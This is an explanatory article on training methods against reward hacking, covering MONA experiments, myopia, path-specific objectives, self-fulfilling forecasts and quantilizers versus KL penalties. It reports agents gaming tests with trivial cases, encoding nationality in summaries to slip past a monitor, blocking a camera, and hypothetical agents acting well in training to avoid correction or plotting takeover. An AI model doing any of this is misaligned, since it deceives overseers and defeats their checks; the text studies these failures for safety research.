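| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper |

The one-step agent gets the best result by luck, and the two-step agent gets the worst. Proving that such luck will not lead to a hack requires an assumption about which environments the agent will meet. Lindner said the team found no set of assumptions it was really happy with. Farquhar and colleagues argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, because long schemes that look good but are bad are hard to find by accident.

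### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two environments with language models and one with a simple grid. In the language-model environments, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also passed the second step's reward back to the first step. The first step's reward served as the overseer's approval.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness. The agent's reward for the code was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. This setup imitates a situation where developers can't reliably check an agent's work and depend on the agent for part of the evaluation. The experimenters used a separate set of good tests to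 measure how well the code really worked. Gemini could already solve most of the problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this prompt affected its learning in subtle ways.

The researchers trained each kind of agent ten times with different random seeds. The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on the held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged.

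It is not obvious why MONA works here, since a trivial test is still valid and correct and should score as well as a good one. When Filan raised this, Lindner replied that the model does not tend to write trivial tests and that one-step training does not encourage it to start. He added that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not try rewarding correctness alone. Lindner considers the scoring model a fair stand-in for a person, who would find ten identical tests odd even without knowing their purpose. His explanation is plausible, but it means the result depends partly on what the model tends to try first and on an overseer who at least slightly prefers honest work.

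### Loan decisions and hidden information

The second environment had Gemini 1.5 Flash assess made-up loan applications without considering nationality. It first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. It then accepted or rejected the loan, seeing only its own summary.

The experimenters built the data so that an agent could score higher by using nationality. An applicant's cash flow predicted the "right" answer 70% of the time, and nationality always predicted it. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that knew the nationality could average 1.

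Over five seeds, the MONA agent scored close to 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored well above it. The monitor rarely penalised either. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the wording of its summaries without mentioning it. To confirm this, the experimenters swapped the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the answer counted as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change, so nationality was affecting only the ordinary agent's decisions.

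In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left it out and conveyed it indirectly, which suggests that the monitor's penalty for openness did not cause this behavior. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which made the indirect method easier for it to find. If so, hidden reasoning can arise even when developers do not train against a monitor.

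The set-up may also have contributed to MONA's success here. Nothing rewarded the MONA agent for writing a useful summary, but the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything relevant. Lindner expects the agent would do worse with long applications and short summaries. Filan pointed out that a summary might accidentally reveal some information about nationality, and that MONA would then reward the agent for using it in the second step. Lindner guessed that stronger training might lead to this, but thought accidental leaks would matter less in tasks where a hack requires more than one bit of hidden information.

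The team also built a third language-model environment, in which pairs of agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but went back to competing under both methods, so this environment gave no evidence either way.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

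This environment is small enough to calculate the best policy for any horizon from 1 to 50 steps. The experimenters set the approval equal to the expected return of a policy that pushes in only one box. That policy would not exploit a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earns no extra approval. The one-step agent behaved as intended. As the horizon lengthened, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps and eventually from all of them.

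The experimenters added random noise to the approval to simulate a less competent overseer. When the approval was very noisy, the one-step agent often failed at the task, but an agent with a somewhat longer horizon could correct for the overseer's mistakes. Lindner recalled that horizons of roughly five to fifteen steps still gave the intended behaviour. More noise raises the lower end of this range, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for bad advice, but not the upper end, which depends on the length of the hack. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. Outside a test environment, a designer would not know how long the shortest hack is and would have to guess cautiously.

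Random noise is a mild kind of error, though, because it makes the approval worse without systematically favouring the first step of a hack. Filan noted that human mistakes have more structure than this, and Lindner agreed that systematic bias could be a bigger problem. The experiment shows that the method can work with an inaccurate overseer, but it provides little evidence about an overseer who consistently misses the same kind of problem.

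In another test, the team started training with a neural network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior, which suggests that MONA stops rewarding a hack the agent already knows, as well as steering the agent away from discovering it.

### When approval depends on outcomes

It seems wasteful for an overseer to imagine what an action leads to if the overseer could find out. The overseer could have a separate, frozen model finish the task after the agent's first step, and use the model's score as the approval for that step. This seems safe because the agent in training does not take the later steps, so it cannot cooperate with its future self.

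Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. The agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was right. The hack reappeared, as the agent learned to word its summaries so that the frozen model would accept or reject the right people. Swapping nationalities again changed the decisions.

In the causal diagram, the approval now depends on the frozen model's later decision, which the agent can influence. The frozen model never learned a code and didn't need one, because it already responded to how a summary described the applicant. Removing the agent's future self from the loop therefore doesn't prevent the hack if something else in the loop will complete it.

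Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval, ordered from safest to least safe. They used roughly the second in their main language-model experiments.

| How the overseer decides on approval | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Plans the overseer can understand |
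| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the forecaster foresees but does not explain |
| Finishes the task, for real or in a simulator, and scores the result | Nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | Almost any hack that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the actual outcome | The same hacks as in ordinary training |

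More foresight can make approval less safe, as in the prediction market. Traders might notice that a loan summary hints at nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer, seeing only the high forecast, would then approve the summary.

Filan and Lindner agreed that this kind of failure happens when an overseer can tell that an action will lead to a high score but not how. An overseer who does not foresee that the camera trick will earn points gives it no special approval, and one who foresees the points and understands where they come from rejects it. Lindner thinks it is unusual to foresee the score but not its source when a person simply thinks a plan through. Filan suggested that it might be common when an agent delegates. If the agent proposes to set up a company or a program to pursue some target, the overseer can reasonably predict that the target will be met without being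 able to predict how. Lindner accepted that approval would then amount to rewarding the outcome in advance, and said the team had no general solution.

### How this differs from process supervision

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its work, either in addition to feedback on the final answer or instead of it. This sounds like MONA, and Lindner said that some researchers used to use the term for exactly that approach. The term now means scoring individual steps while still training the model to maximise the sum of the scores.

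The loan experiment shows why summing the rewards matters. Suppose a neutral summary and one that hints at nationality both get past the monitor, so each scores 0. The neutral summary leads to decisions worth 0.4 on average, and the other to decisions worth 1. An agent that maximises the sum learns to hint, because hinting earns a total of 1 instead of 0.4. A MONA agent choosing a summary has no incentive to hint, since it gets 0 either way. Both agents in the language-model experiments received step-by-step rewards, so the ordinary agents were also trained with process supervision, yet they still learned multi-step hacks.

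Scoring each step has advantages. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent rewarded only for its final result can take any shortcut, such as calling a search tool and then guessing the answer. Checking each tool call makes that harder. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents, describes step-level rewards as denser and possibly harder to game, but adds that a model may learn to disguise its reasoning from monitors.

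Many training methods combine rewards for individual steps with a reward for the final result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several, including Reward-SQL, which trains a model to write database queries. Rewarding the result makes sense when a program can reliably check it. When the final reward is only a proxy, training on the sum of the two rewards pushes the model towards steps that look good and also help it exploit the proxy. Such steps may be harder to detect than openly bad ones.

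### Single-step hacks, step size and lost ability

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the coding environment, an agent could write good tests and then write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Lindner said that this sometimes happened, and the experimenters discouraged it by penalising long code. Similarly, a chatbot can earn undeserved approval in a single response by flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to find and fix because the agent has fewer options within one step. They call this argument pragmatic, and it depends on how big a step is.

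A step could be one click, one message or an hour's work. Longer steps give the agent more room to find good solutions, but also more room to deceive the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that an overseer can judge accurately, as long as it is safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. As with a safe planning horizon, that limit depends on how capable the agent is, and nobody knows how short it would be for a strongly superhuman one.

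MONA can produce an agent that is better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the return that an expert would earn after it. At every step, the agent then takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, such an agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. Lindner gave the example of research, where a supervisor can often recognise an excellent proposal that they could not have thought of themselves. If approval were based on the best possible policy for the measured reward, MONA would find that policy too. But if the measured reward is a flawed proxy, the best policy for it may be a hack, so an overseer with perfect foresight about the proxy would bring back the problem of reward hacking.

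The drawback, illustrated earlier by Move 37, is that the agent does not learn strategies whose value no overseer can see in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that Move 37 is the best example, because Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. Some opening moves that Go programs discovered are better examples, because players could not see their point without looking about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested measuring the drawback directly by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and thought such a program might become significantly superhuman.

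Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it, because it could probably still be detected before it did catastrophic harm. Auditors could still detect many hacks by later models, as in the coding audit described earlier. The case for MONA is stronger where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against an imperfect monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is whatever the monitor misses.

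### Replacing the ideal overseer

The camera experiments calculated approval from a policy known to behave well, which no real overseer would have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried using learned approval instead. Heath first checked the data that DeepMind had released for neural-network agents in this environment. After ordinary training, the agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This check confirmed what the released data contain but did not independently repeat the training.

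For the learned overseer, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of behaviour, one to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between their predictions. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's configurations were run only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so, as Heath acknowledges, the absence of hacking may only mean that the approval was too weak to teach the agent much. Longer training could make the agent more competent, or it could lead to hacking again.

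## Why short-horizon training may not yield a short-sighted agent

MONA trains an agent on one step at a time, but this does not determine how the trained agent will act or what it will consider when choosing an action. Writers on AI safety have used "myopia" for the training, the behaviour and the reasoning. Short-horizon training rewards each action without counting what happens after it. Short-sighted behaviour never gives up anything now for a later gain. Short-sighted reasoning does not consider later consequences.

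An agent can act short-sightedly in training while reasoning about the distant future. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay co-written by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gives the example of an agent that can press a button that adds 1 point to its score in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. Training that counts only the current episode's points favours pressing. One agent might learn to press out of habit. Another might work out that its trainers would correct it if it refrained, and press in order to stay unchanged until they put it to use. The two behave identically in training, but the second may behave differently later. Far-sighted behaviour does not require far-sighted reasoning either, since a squirrel that buries nuts by instinct provides for the winter without thinking about it.

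Experiments have shown that short-horizon training does not even rule out an agent that leaves the button alone.

### When an outer loop looks further ahead

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can change their own future inputs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A news recommender, for example, could raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The researchers built small "unit tests" to check whether a learner would exploit such an opportunity when its training was meant to hide it.

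One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent trained with γ = 0 should defect, and it passes the test if it does.

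Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Every few steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of agents from the best-scoring 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own learning rule still had γ = 0.

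The outer loop compared agents by their reward on the last step of each interval. An agent that had been defecting had usually defected on the step before, so it scored −0.5, while a steady cooperator scored 0. The outer loop therefore kept copying the cooperators, even though the learning rule pushed each agent towards defecting.

Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step, so a longer horizon does not fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploited a correlation between cooperation and higher scores, which arises because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too. To check this, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with γ = 0 and no outer loop. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation earn 0 and defection earn −0.5. In 10 of 30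 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. This result needed a contrived start, including a false memory of a defection that had gone badly. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

In the other unit test, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing more than 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training again passed, but population-based training often led the learner to accept a worse score now for a better one later.

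Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If an agent cooperates, the next agent in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperators no longer outscore their rivals. Context swapping reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten agents and replacement at every step. Q-learning with context swapping passed the test every time.

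Context swapping did not work as a remedy in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations visited more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, over 20 trials, with an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps. The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. The copies of the environment had become different from one another, so each swap gave a recommender a different audience.

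The experimenters built the drift into this simulation, so it is not evidence of how much real recommenders change people. But it shows that developers cannot infer an agent's incentives from its learning rule alone. A company that trains several models and keeps the one with the best results after a month is also running an outer loop with a one-month horizon.

### Removing an incentive by its causal path

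A short horizon removes an agent's incentive to influence anything whose reward comes late, including things it ought to influence. A recommender, for example, should be able to earn its users' loyalty over months, but not by reshaping their tastes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing only the incentive to influence things the agent should leave alone, such as those tastes.

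Part of the world is "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers can't easily say which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and a recommender that tried to change them could do damage. The agent can plan any distance ahead, but its objective doesn't count any reward it gains by changing the delicate part.

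To compute this objective, designers choose a default action ā and estimate how the delicate state Z would develop after it. They then score each candidate action a as if Z had developed in that way:

Ordinary objective: E[ U(a, Z after a) ]

Path-specific objective: E[ U(a, Z after ā) ]

U is the total reward. In the second line, changing the action a cannot change Z, so no causal path leads from the action through Z to the reward, and the agent has no control incentive over Z. The default can come from a trusted policy, from a rule for how Z normally changes, or from holding Z at its present value.

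In a small example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the objective instead treats the person's position as the delicate state and holds it at its present value, the short path looks blocked whether or not the agent pushes, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It does not stop to help, because the objective removes the incentive to push but does not add one to rescue.

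Farquhar and colleagues also ran the news simulation with users' interests as the delicate state. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of default reduced the drift in interests without meaningfully lowering accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Users' loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because the recommenders became more accurate.

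Some drift remained because users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They have no general way to prove stability. A recommender can cause harm just by showing a user the articles they find most interesting, if those articles also radicalise them.

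The calculation also requires a simulator or strong assumptions, because no experiment can show what the same world would do after both a and ā. The designers must observe the delicate state, which is difficult when that state consists of beliefs, and decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral question. The method allows more useful planning than a short horizon does, but the designers must understand the environment much better.

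### Ngo's argument against short-horizon training

Context swapping and path-specific objectives both change what training rewards. Ngo questions whether removing later outcomes from the training signal does anything to produce short-sighted reasoning. Let M(s, a) be the score an overseer gives to action a in state s. For any such scores, there is a reward that makes a long-horizon agent rank its actions in the same way:

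R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In the example of the cup-fetching robot, the first step round the vase scored 43 and the best step after it scores 44. With no discounting, the equivalent reward is 43 − 44 = −1. The step towards the camera scored 41 and the best step after it scores 42, which also gives −1. The formula has recovered the original charge of one point per step.

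The robot can therefore earn approval for each step by planning its whole route to the cup, as a long-horizon robot would. Ngo concludes that the same kinds of thinking succeed under both kinds of training, so there is little reason to expect only short-horizon training to produce short-sighted reasoning.

Defenders of approval training mostly accept this conclusion about reasoning, but reply that people make different mistakes when using the two methods. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to drive in circles because that collected points, but a person scoring its moves would not have approved of them. A small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan the best one available, whereas an overseer scoring each step would have to approve many bad steps for the plan to succeed. The equivalence does not weaken this reply, because the converted reward already contains the overseer's judgement,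 so a long-horizon robot trained on it would also walk to the cup and ignore the camera.

Ngo answers that this protection disappears when overseers want highly capable agents. An overseer who approves whatever seems likely to collect the most berries will also approve of taking over the farm if that seems likely to collect the most. The defenders say that a person would see the takeover coming and disapprove. They and Ngo disagree partly about whether people can judge an action by anything other than its estimated results, and partly about whether the overseer, perhaps with help from other AI systems, can stay more capable than the agent.

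Ngo also argues that an agent trained on approval could still manipulate its overseer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda in the book. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, and may be persuaded by it and so reward the opening. If the prediction is too vague for that, it may also be too vague to judge honest long-term plans, such as choosing the bolts a rocket will need in several months.

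A rough forecast could be useful without being persuasive if persuasion depends on exact wording more than engineering depends on exact detail, but Ngo thinks the opposite is more likely. An agent could also be trained only to do what a person would do. It would then get no reward for the effects of its actions, so it would gain nothing by persuading the overseer. Ngo accepts this but doubts that imitation will keep up with other methods.

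Ngo wrote before the MONA experiments, in which one-step training prevented Gemini from hiding nationality in its loan summaries. But those experiments tested behaviour, and Ngo's claim is mainly about reasoning.

### Defining a short-sighted agent

If short-sighted training isn't enough, developers need to know what property they want the trained agent to have. Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of agents, began by asking why some training methods seem to produce short-sighted agents anyway. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski considers a neural network that could answer one question slightly wrongly in a way that made the next question much easier. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network, weakens the connections that produced the wrong answer. It strengthens the connections that answered the easy question well, but those are not necessarily the ones that made it easy.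 The network therefore tends to lose the habit of manipulating questions.

Demski notes an exception when a single part of the network both makes the next question easy and answers it, because that part then gets all the credit. This could happen if the network contains an inner optimiser, a part that searches for ways to achieve some goal. The argument also covers only behaviour that affects training, and an inner optimiser could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having long-term aims.

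Demski's *Defining Myopia* (2019) attempts a formal definition. Let f(n, i) be the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. An agent that counts only the next reward has f(n, i) = 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. Demski suggests calling an objective myopic if the weights depend on which decision the agent is making, so that its present and future selves disagree. An agent with a ten-step horizon that moves forward with each decision fits this definition. As in the earlier example, it would not begin a ten-step takeover but would finish one already under way. An agent with ordinary discounting does not fit, because it ranks future plans the same way today and tomorrow. Demski later called these definitions too hasty.

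Hubinger wanted something stricter because he aimed to rule out agents that behave well in training only to gain an advantage later. In reply to Demski, he proposed an agent whose objective concerns only its own output and disregards what that output causes. An agent that imitates a person could have such an objective. Demski objected that any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output by the value of its expected results, which is essentially Ngo's equivalence. Hubinger agreed that the scores must not be calculated from consequences. This condition rules out the main alternative to imitation, which is approval based on predicted usefulness. It also applies to how the agent reasons, which its behaviour may not reveal.

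Even an agent that cares only about its present reward might not press the button. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that expects its predecessors to have reasoned exactly as it does. If they all press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9 points, and if none presses, each gets 0. The agent may therefore treat its own decision not to press as evidence that the previous agent didn't press either. In the Q-learning runs, the agent followed a similar correlation without any such reasoning.

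An agent that considers only what its own action causes would still press, because the previous agent's choice is already fixed. The essay suggests designing agents to reason this way, but adds that such an agent might rewrite itself if it saw that others did better. A later comment on the essay argues that common reinforcement learning methods reward pressing because they adjust individual actions, and that selection between whole policies is more likely to favour agents that cooperate across time. The results of Krueger and colleagues fit this argument, which makes this failure less of a worry for agents trained only by ordinary reinforcement learning.

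### Predictions that make themselves true

A short horizon also fails to prevent manipulation that benefits the agent immediately. Suppose an influential forecaster must predict whether a bank will fail. If it publishes "the bank will fail", customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time. If it publishes "the bank will survive", the bank survives 80% of the time. A forecaster whose only goal is to make this one forecast accurate does best by predicting failure and thereby causing it.

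Demski points out that this agent meets even the strictest time-based definition, because it gives no weight to later rewards. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores the problem through a story about a prediction machine. Better scoring does not fully solve the problem, because scoring rules that normally make honesty the best policy can reward a dishonest forecast when the forecast affects the outcome.

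Hubinger is not very worried, provided that the system isn't choosing between self-fulfilling predictions to achieve some further aim. Training a forecaster on past events also helps, because its predictions can't change the answers and so training never rewards it for influencing them. This protection weakens if developers keep training it on events that its published forecasts have affected. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that even a forecaster that knows little about itself could make self-fulfilling predictions if it believes in highly accurate predictors.

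A path-specific objective addresses the incentive directly by basing the forecaster's score on what would have happened to the bank if nobody had read the forecast. Developers could measure this by keeping some forecasts secret until the outcome is known, though nobody could use those forecasts in the meantime.

### Long-term aims in language models

Language models first learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in existing text. This training has a short horizon, and because the text is fixed, it doesn't reward a model for choosing a word that would make later words easier to predict. But predicting the next move of a character who is plotting a murder may require working out the character's plan. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) lists simulating far-sighted people as one of six ways a model could become far-sighted. Others include outer training loops and objectives, such as approval,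 that contain estimates of future consequences.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, often with one reward at the end of a task. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares several aims that such training might produce. One model might want a high reward for the whole episode, while another might want only a high return from its current action onwards. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, these are equal, so training cannot distinguish the two models. Redwood Research suggests that MONA could favour the second kind by giving each action its own approval. Developers could then stop using approval when they deployed the model. It would work towards the final reward like any other model, but it might be less able to coordinate its separate actions towards a takeover.

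The proposal depends on the model learning to care about return rather than something that was merely correlated with it in training. It also depends on what the model counts as an episode. A model trained on one-hour tasks might treat a month of deployment as one long episode, which could make a slow takeover worthwhile to it.

A model with a long-term aim can also do well on short tasks, because pleasing its trainers keeps it in use. Many long-term aims would lead a model to do this, which is a reason to expect that training might produce one of them. Redwood Research offers a reason to expect the opposite, which is that such a model has to reason from its aim to the need for a high reward, and this extra step might fade or never develop because training doesn't require it. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* argues that aims reaching beyond the episode become more likely when episodes are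 long, and also when short episodes are designed to teach long-term planning. An overseer who approves single steps for their value to a year-long project may be teaching such planning.

Behaviour in training can't show which aim a model has. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of every level. It learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. To test language models for reward-seeking, they give the models contrasting beliefs about what will earn a reward and observe whether their behaviour changes to match. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes how to instil these beliefs through further training on synthetic documents. Following the belief suggests that a model is pursuing reward, but it might want the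 reward for its own sake or as a means to a later aim. Distinguishing between these would require a test in which the later aim and the immediate reward favour different actions.

If developers did obtain a short-sighted model, they would have trouble using it for questions whose answers won't be known for years. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes a chain of short predictions. To forecast an event four years away, the model would predict what it will forecast a year from now, and its reward would depend on that later forecast. Only the last prediction in the chain would be scored against the event. Each prediction has a short horizon, but together they produce a forecast four years ahead. That forecast is only as good as the later ones, though, because a model that expects its later forecast to be wrong earns the most reward by giving the same wrong answer now.

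## Staying close to a trusted policy: quantilizers and KL penalties

A short planning horizon limits slow schemes, but an agent can also do harm quickly. Another approach keeps the agent close to a baseline policy, such as the way experienced people do the job, without shortening its horizon. If those people almost never do anything disastrous, an agent that acts much as they do should rarely do so either, even if nobody has identified the possible disasters. But an agent that only copied people would gain nothing from its proxy reward, so designers have to decide how much more often than the baseline it may take a high-scoring action. A quantilizer sets a fixed limit on this increase, while a KL penalty reduces the agent's reward more the further its policy moves from the baseline.

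### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The quantilizer ranks the actions the baseline might take by their expected proxy reward and keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability. It then picks one at random, with probability proportional to the baseline's. With q = 1 it copies the baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

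Suppose the cup-fetching robot has three actions, with new proxy rewards. Human porters take a long way round the vase 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and a short way round 9.9% of the time, for a reward of 2. The other 0.1% of the time, as a joke, they hold up a photograph of a cup to the camera. This earns a reward of 10 but does harm, because somebody was relying on the cup. A maximiser always holds up the photograph. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the highest-reward 10% of what the porters do, which consists of the photograph and the short way. It makes each ten times as likely, so it takes the short way 99% of the time and holds up the photograph 1% of the time.

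This scaling is the source of the guarantee. Write π₀ for the baseline and π_q for the quantilizer. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so π_q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ π_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. If the photograph has a cost of 100 and the other actions have a cost of 0, the porters' expected cost is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 and the quantilizer's is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The quantilizer's expected cost is ten times the porters', the most the bound allows, because all the cost lies in the top-scoring tenth.

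The designers don't have to write the cost down, only believe that the baseline's average cost is small. The cost cannot be negative, because otherwise large harms and large benefits could cancel out in the baseline's average, and the quantilizer might select mostly the harms.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit costs in this way. This is because a policy can meet the bound for every possible cost only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy does, and the quantilizer raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to that limit first.

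Choosing q is harder. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, start from the average amount c by which the proxy overrates the baseline's actions. A quantilizer's choice is then overrated by at most c/q on average, so designers who can tolerate an error of r should set q = c/r. Demski and Garrabrant object that nobody has said where a trusted baseline comes from, how to estimate c or how to pick r. They also warn that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the quantilizer suddenly fails. In the example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average proxy reward from 2.08 to 2.8, but the robot holds up the photograph 10% of the time, and at q = 0.001 it does so every time.

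### What a KL penalty does to the same choice

An agent with a KL penalty maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the baseline. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The agent cannot change the first term, and the second is largest when π equals π*. The same choice then comes out as follows:

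| Policy | Long way | Short way | Photograph | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porters | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 2.08 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% | 8.89 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.84 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 1.17 |

At β = 1, the photograph's eight-point lead over the short way multiplies its relative odds by e⁸, or about 3,000, which easily outweighs the porters' 99-to-1 preference for the short way. At β = 5, the robot is safer than the quantilizer but hardly better than the porters. At β = 2, it gets less proxy reward than the quantilizer and takes nearly eight times as many photographs.

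The example makes the quantilizer look better than it is, because the short way only just fits into the top tenth. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer would take the long way half the time. If the photograph were a harmless discovery that really was worth 10 points, the KL penalty with β = 1 would give by far the best of these policies.

The KL-penalised agent also has a cost guarantee, but a weaker one. It makes no action more than exp((r_max − r̄)/β) times as likely as the baseline does, where r_max is the highest reward and r̄ is the baseline's average. This factor is about 5.9 at β = 5 and about 7,300 at β = 1. The guarantee therefore depends on the size of the rewards. If a faulty camera gave the photograph 1,000 points instead of 10, the quantilizer would act as before because the ranking is unchanged, but the KL-penalised robot would hold up the photograph almost every time, even at β =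 5. Heavy-tailed errors, where a few actions get greatly inflated scores, are one reason to consider the χ² divergence instead.

Such errors are also hard to find in advance. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that rarely gives bad responses and is trained against an automated judge that wrongly prefers them. The judge looks accurate on the model's ordinary output because so few of the responses are bad, but if the KL penalty is weak enough, training makes bad responses dominate the output.

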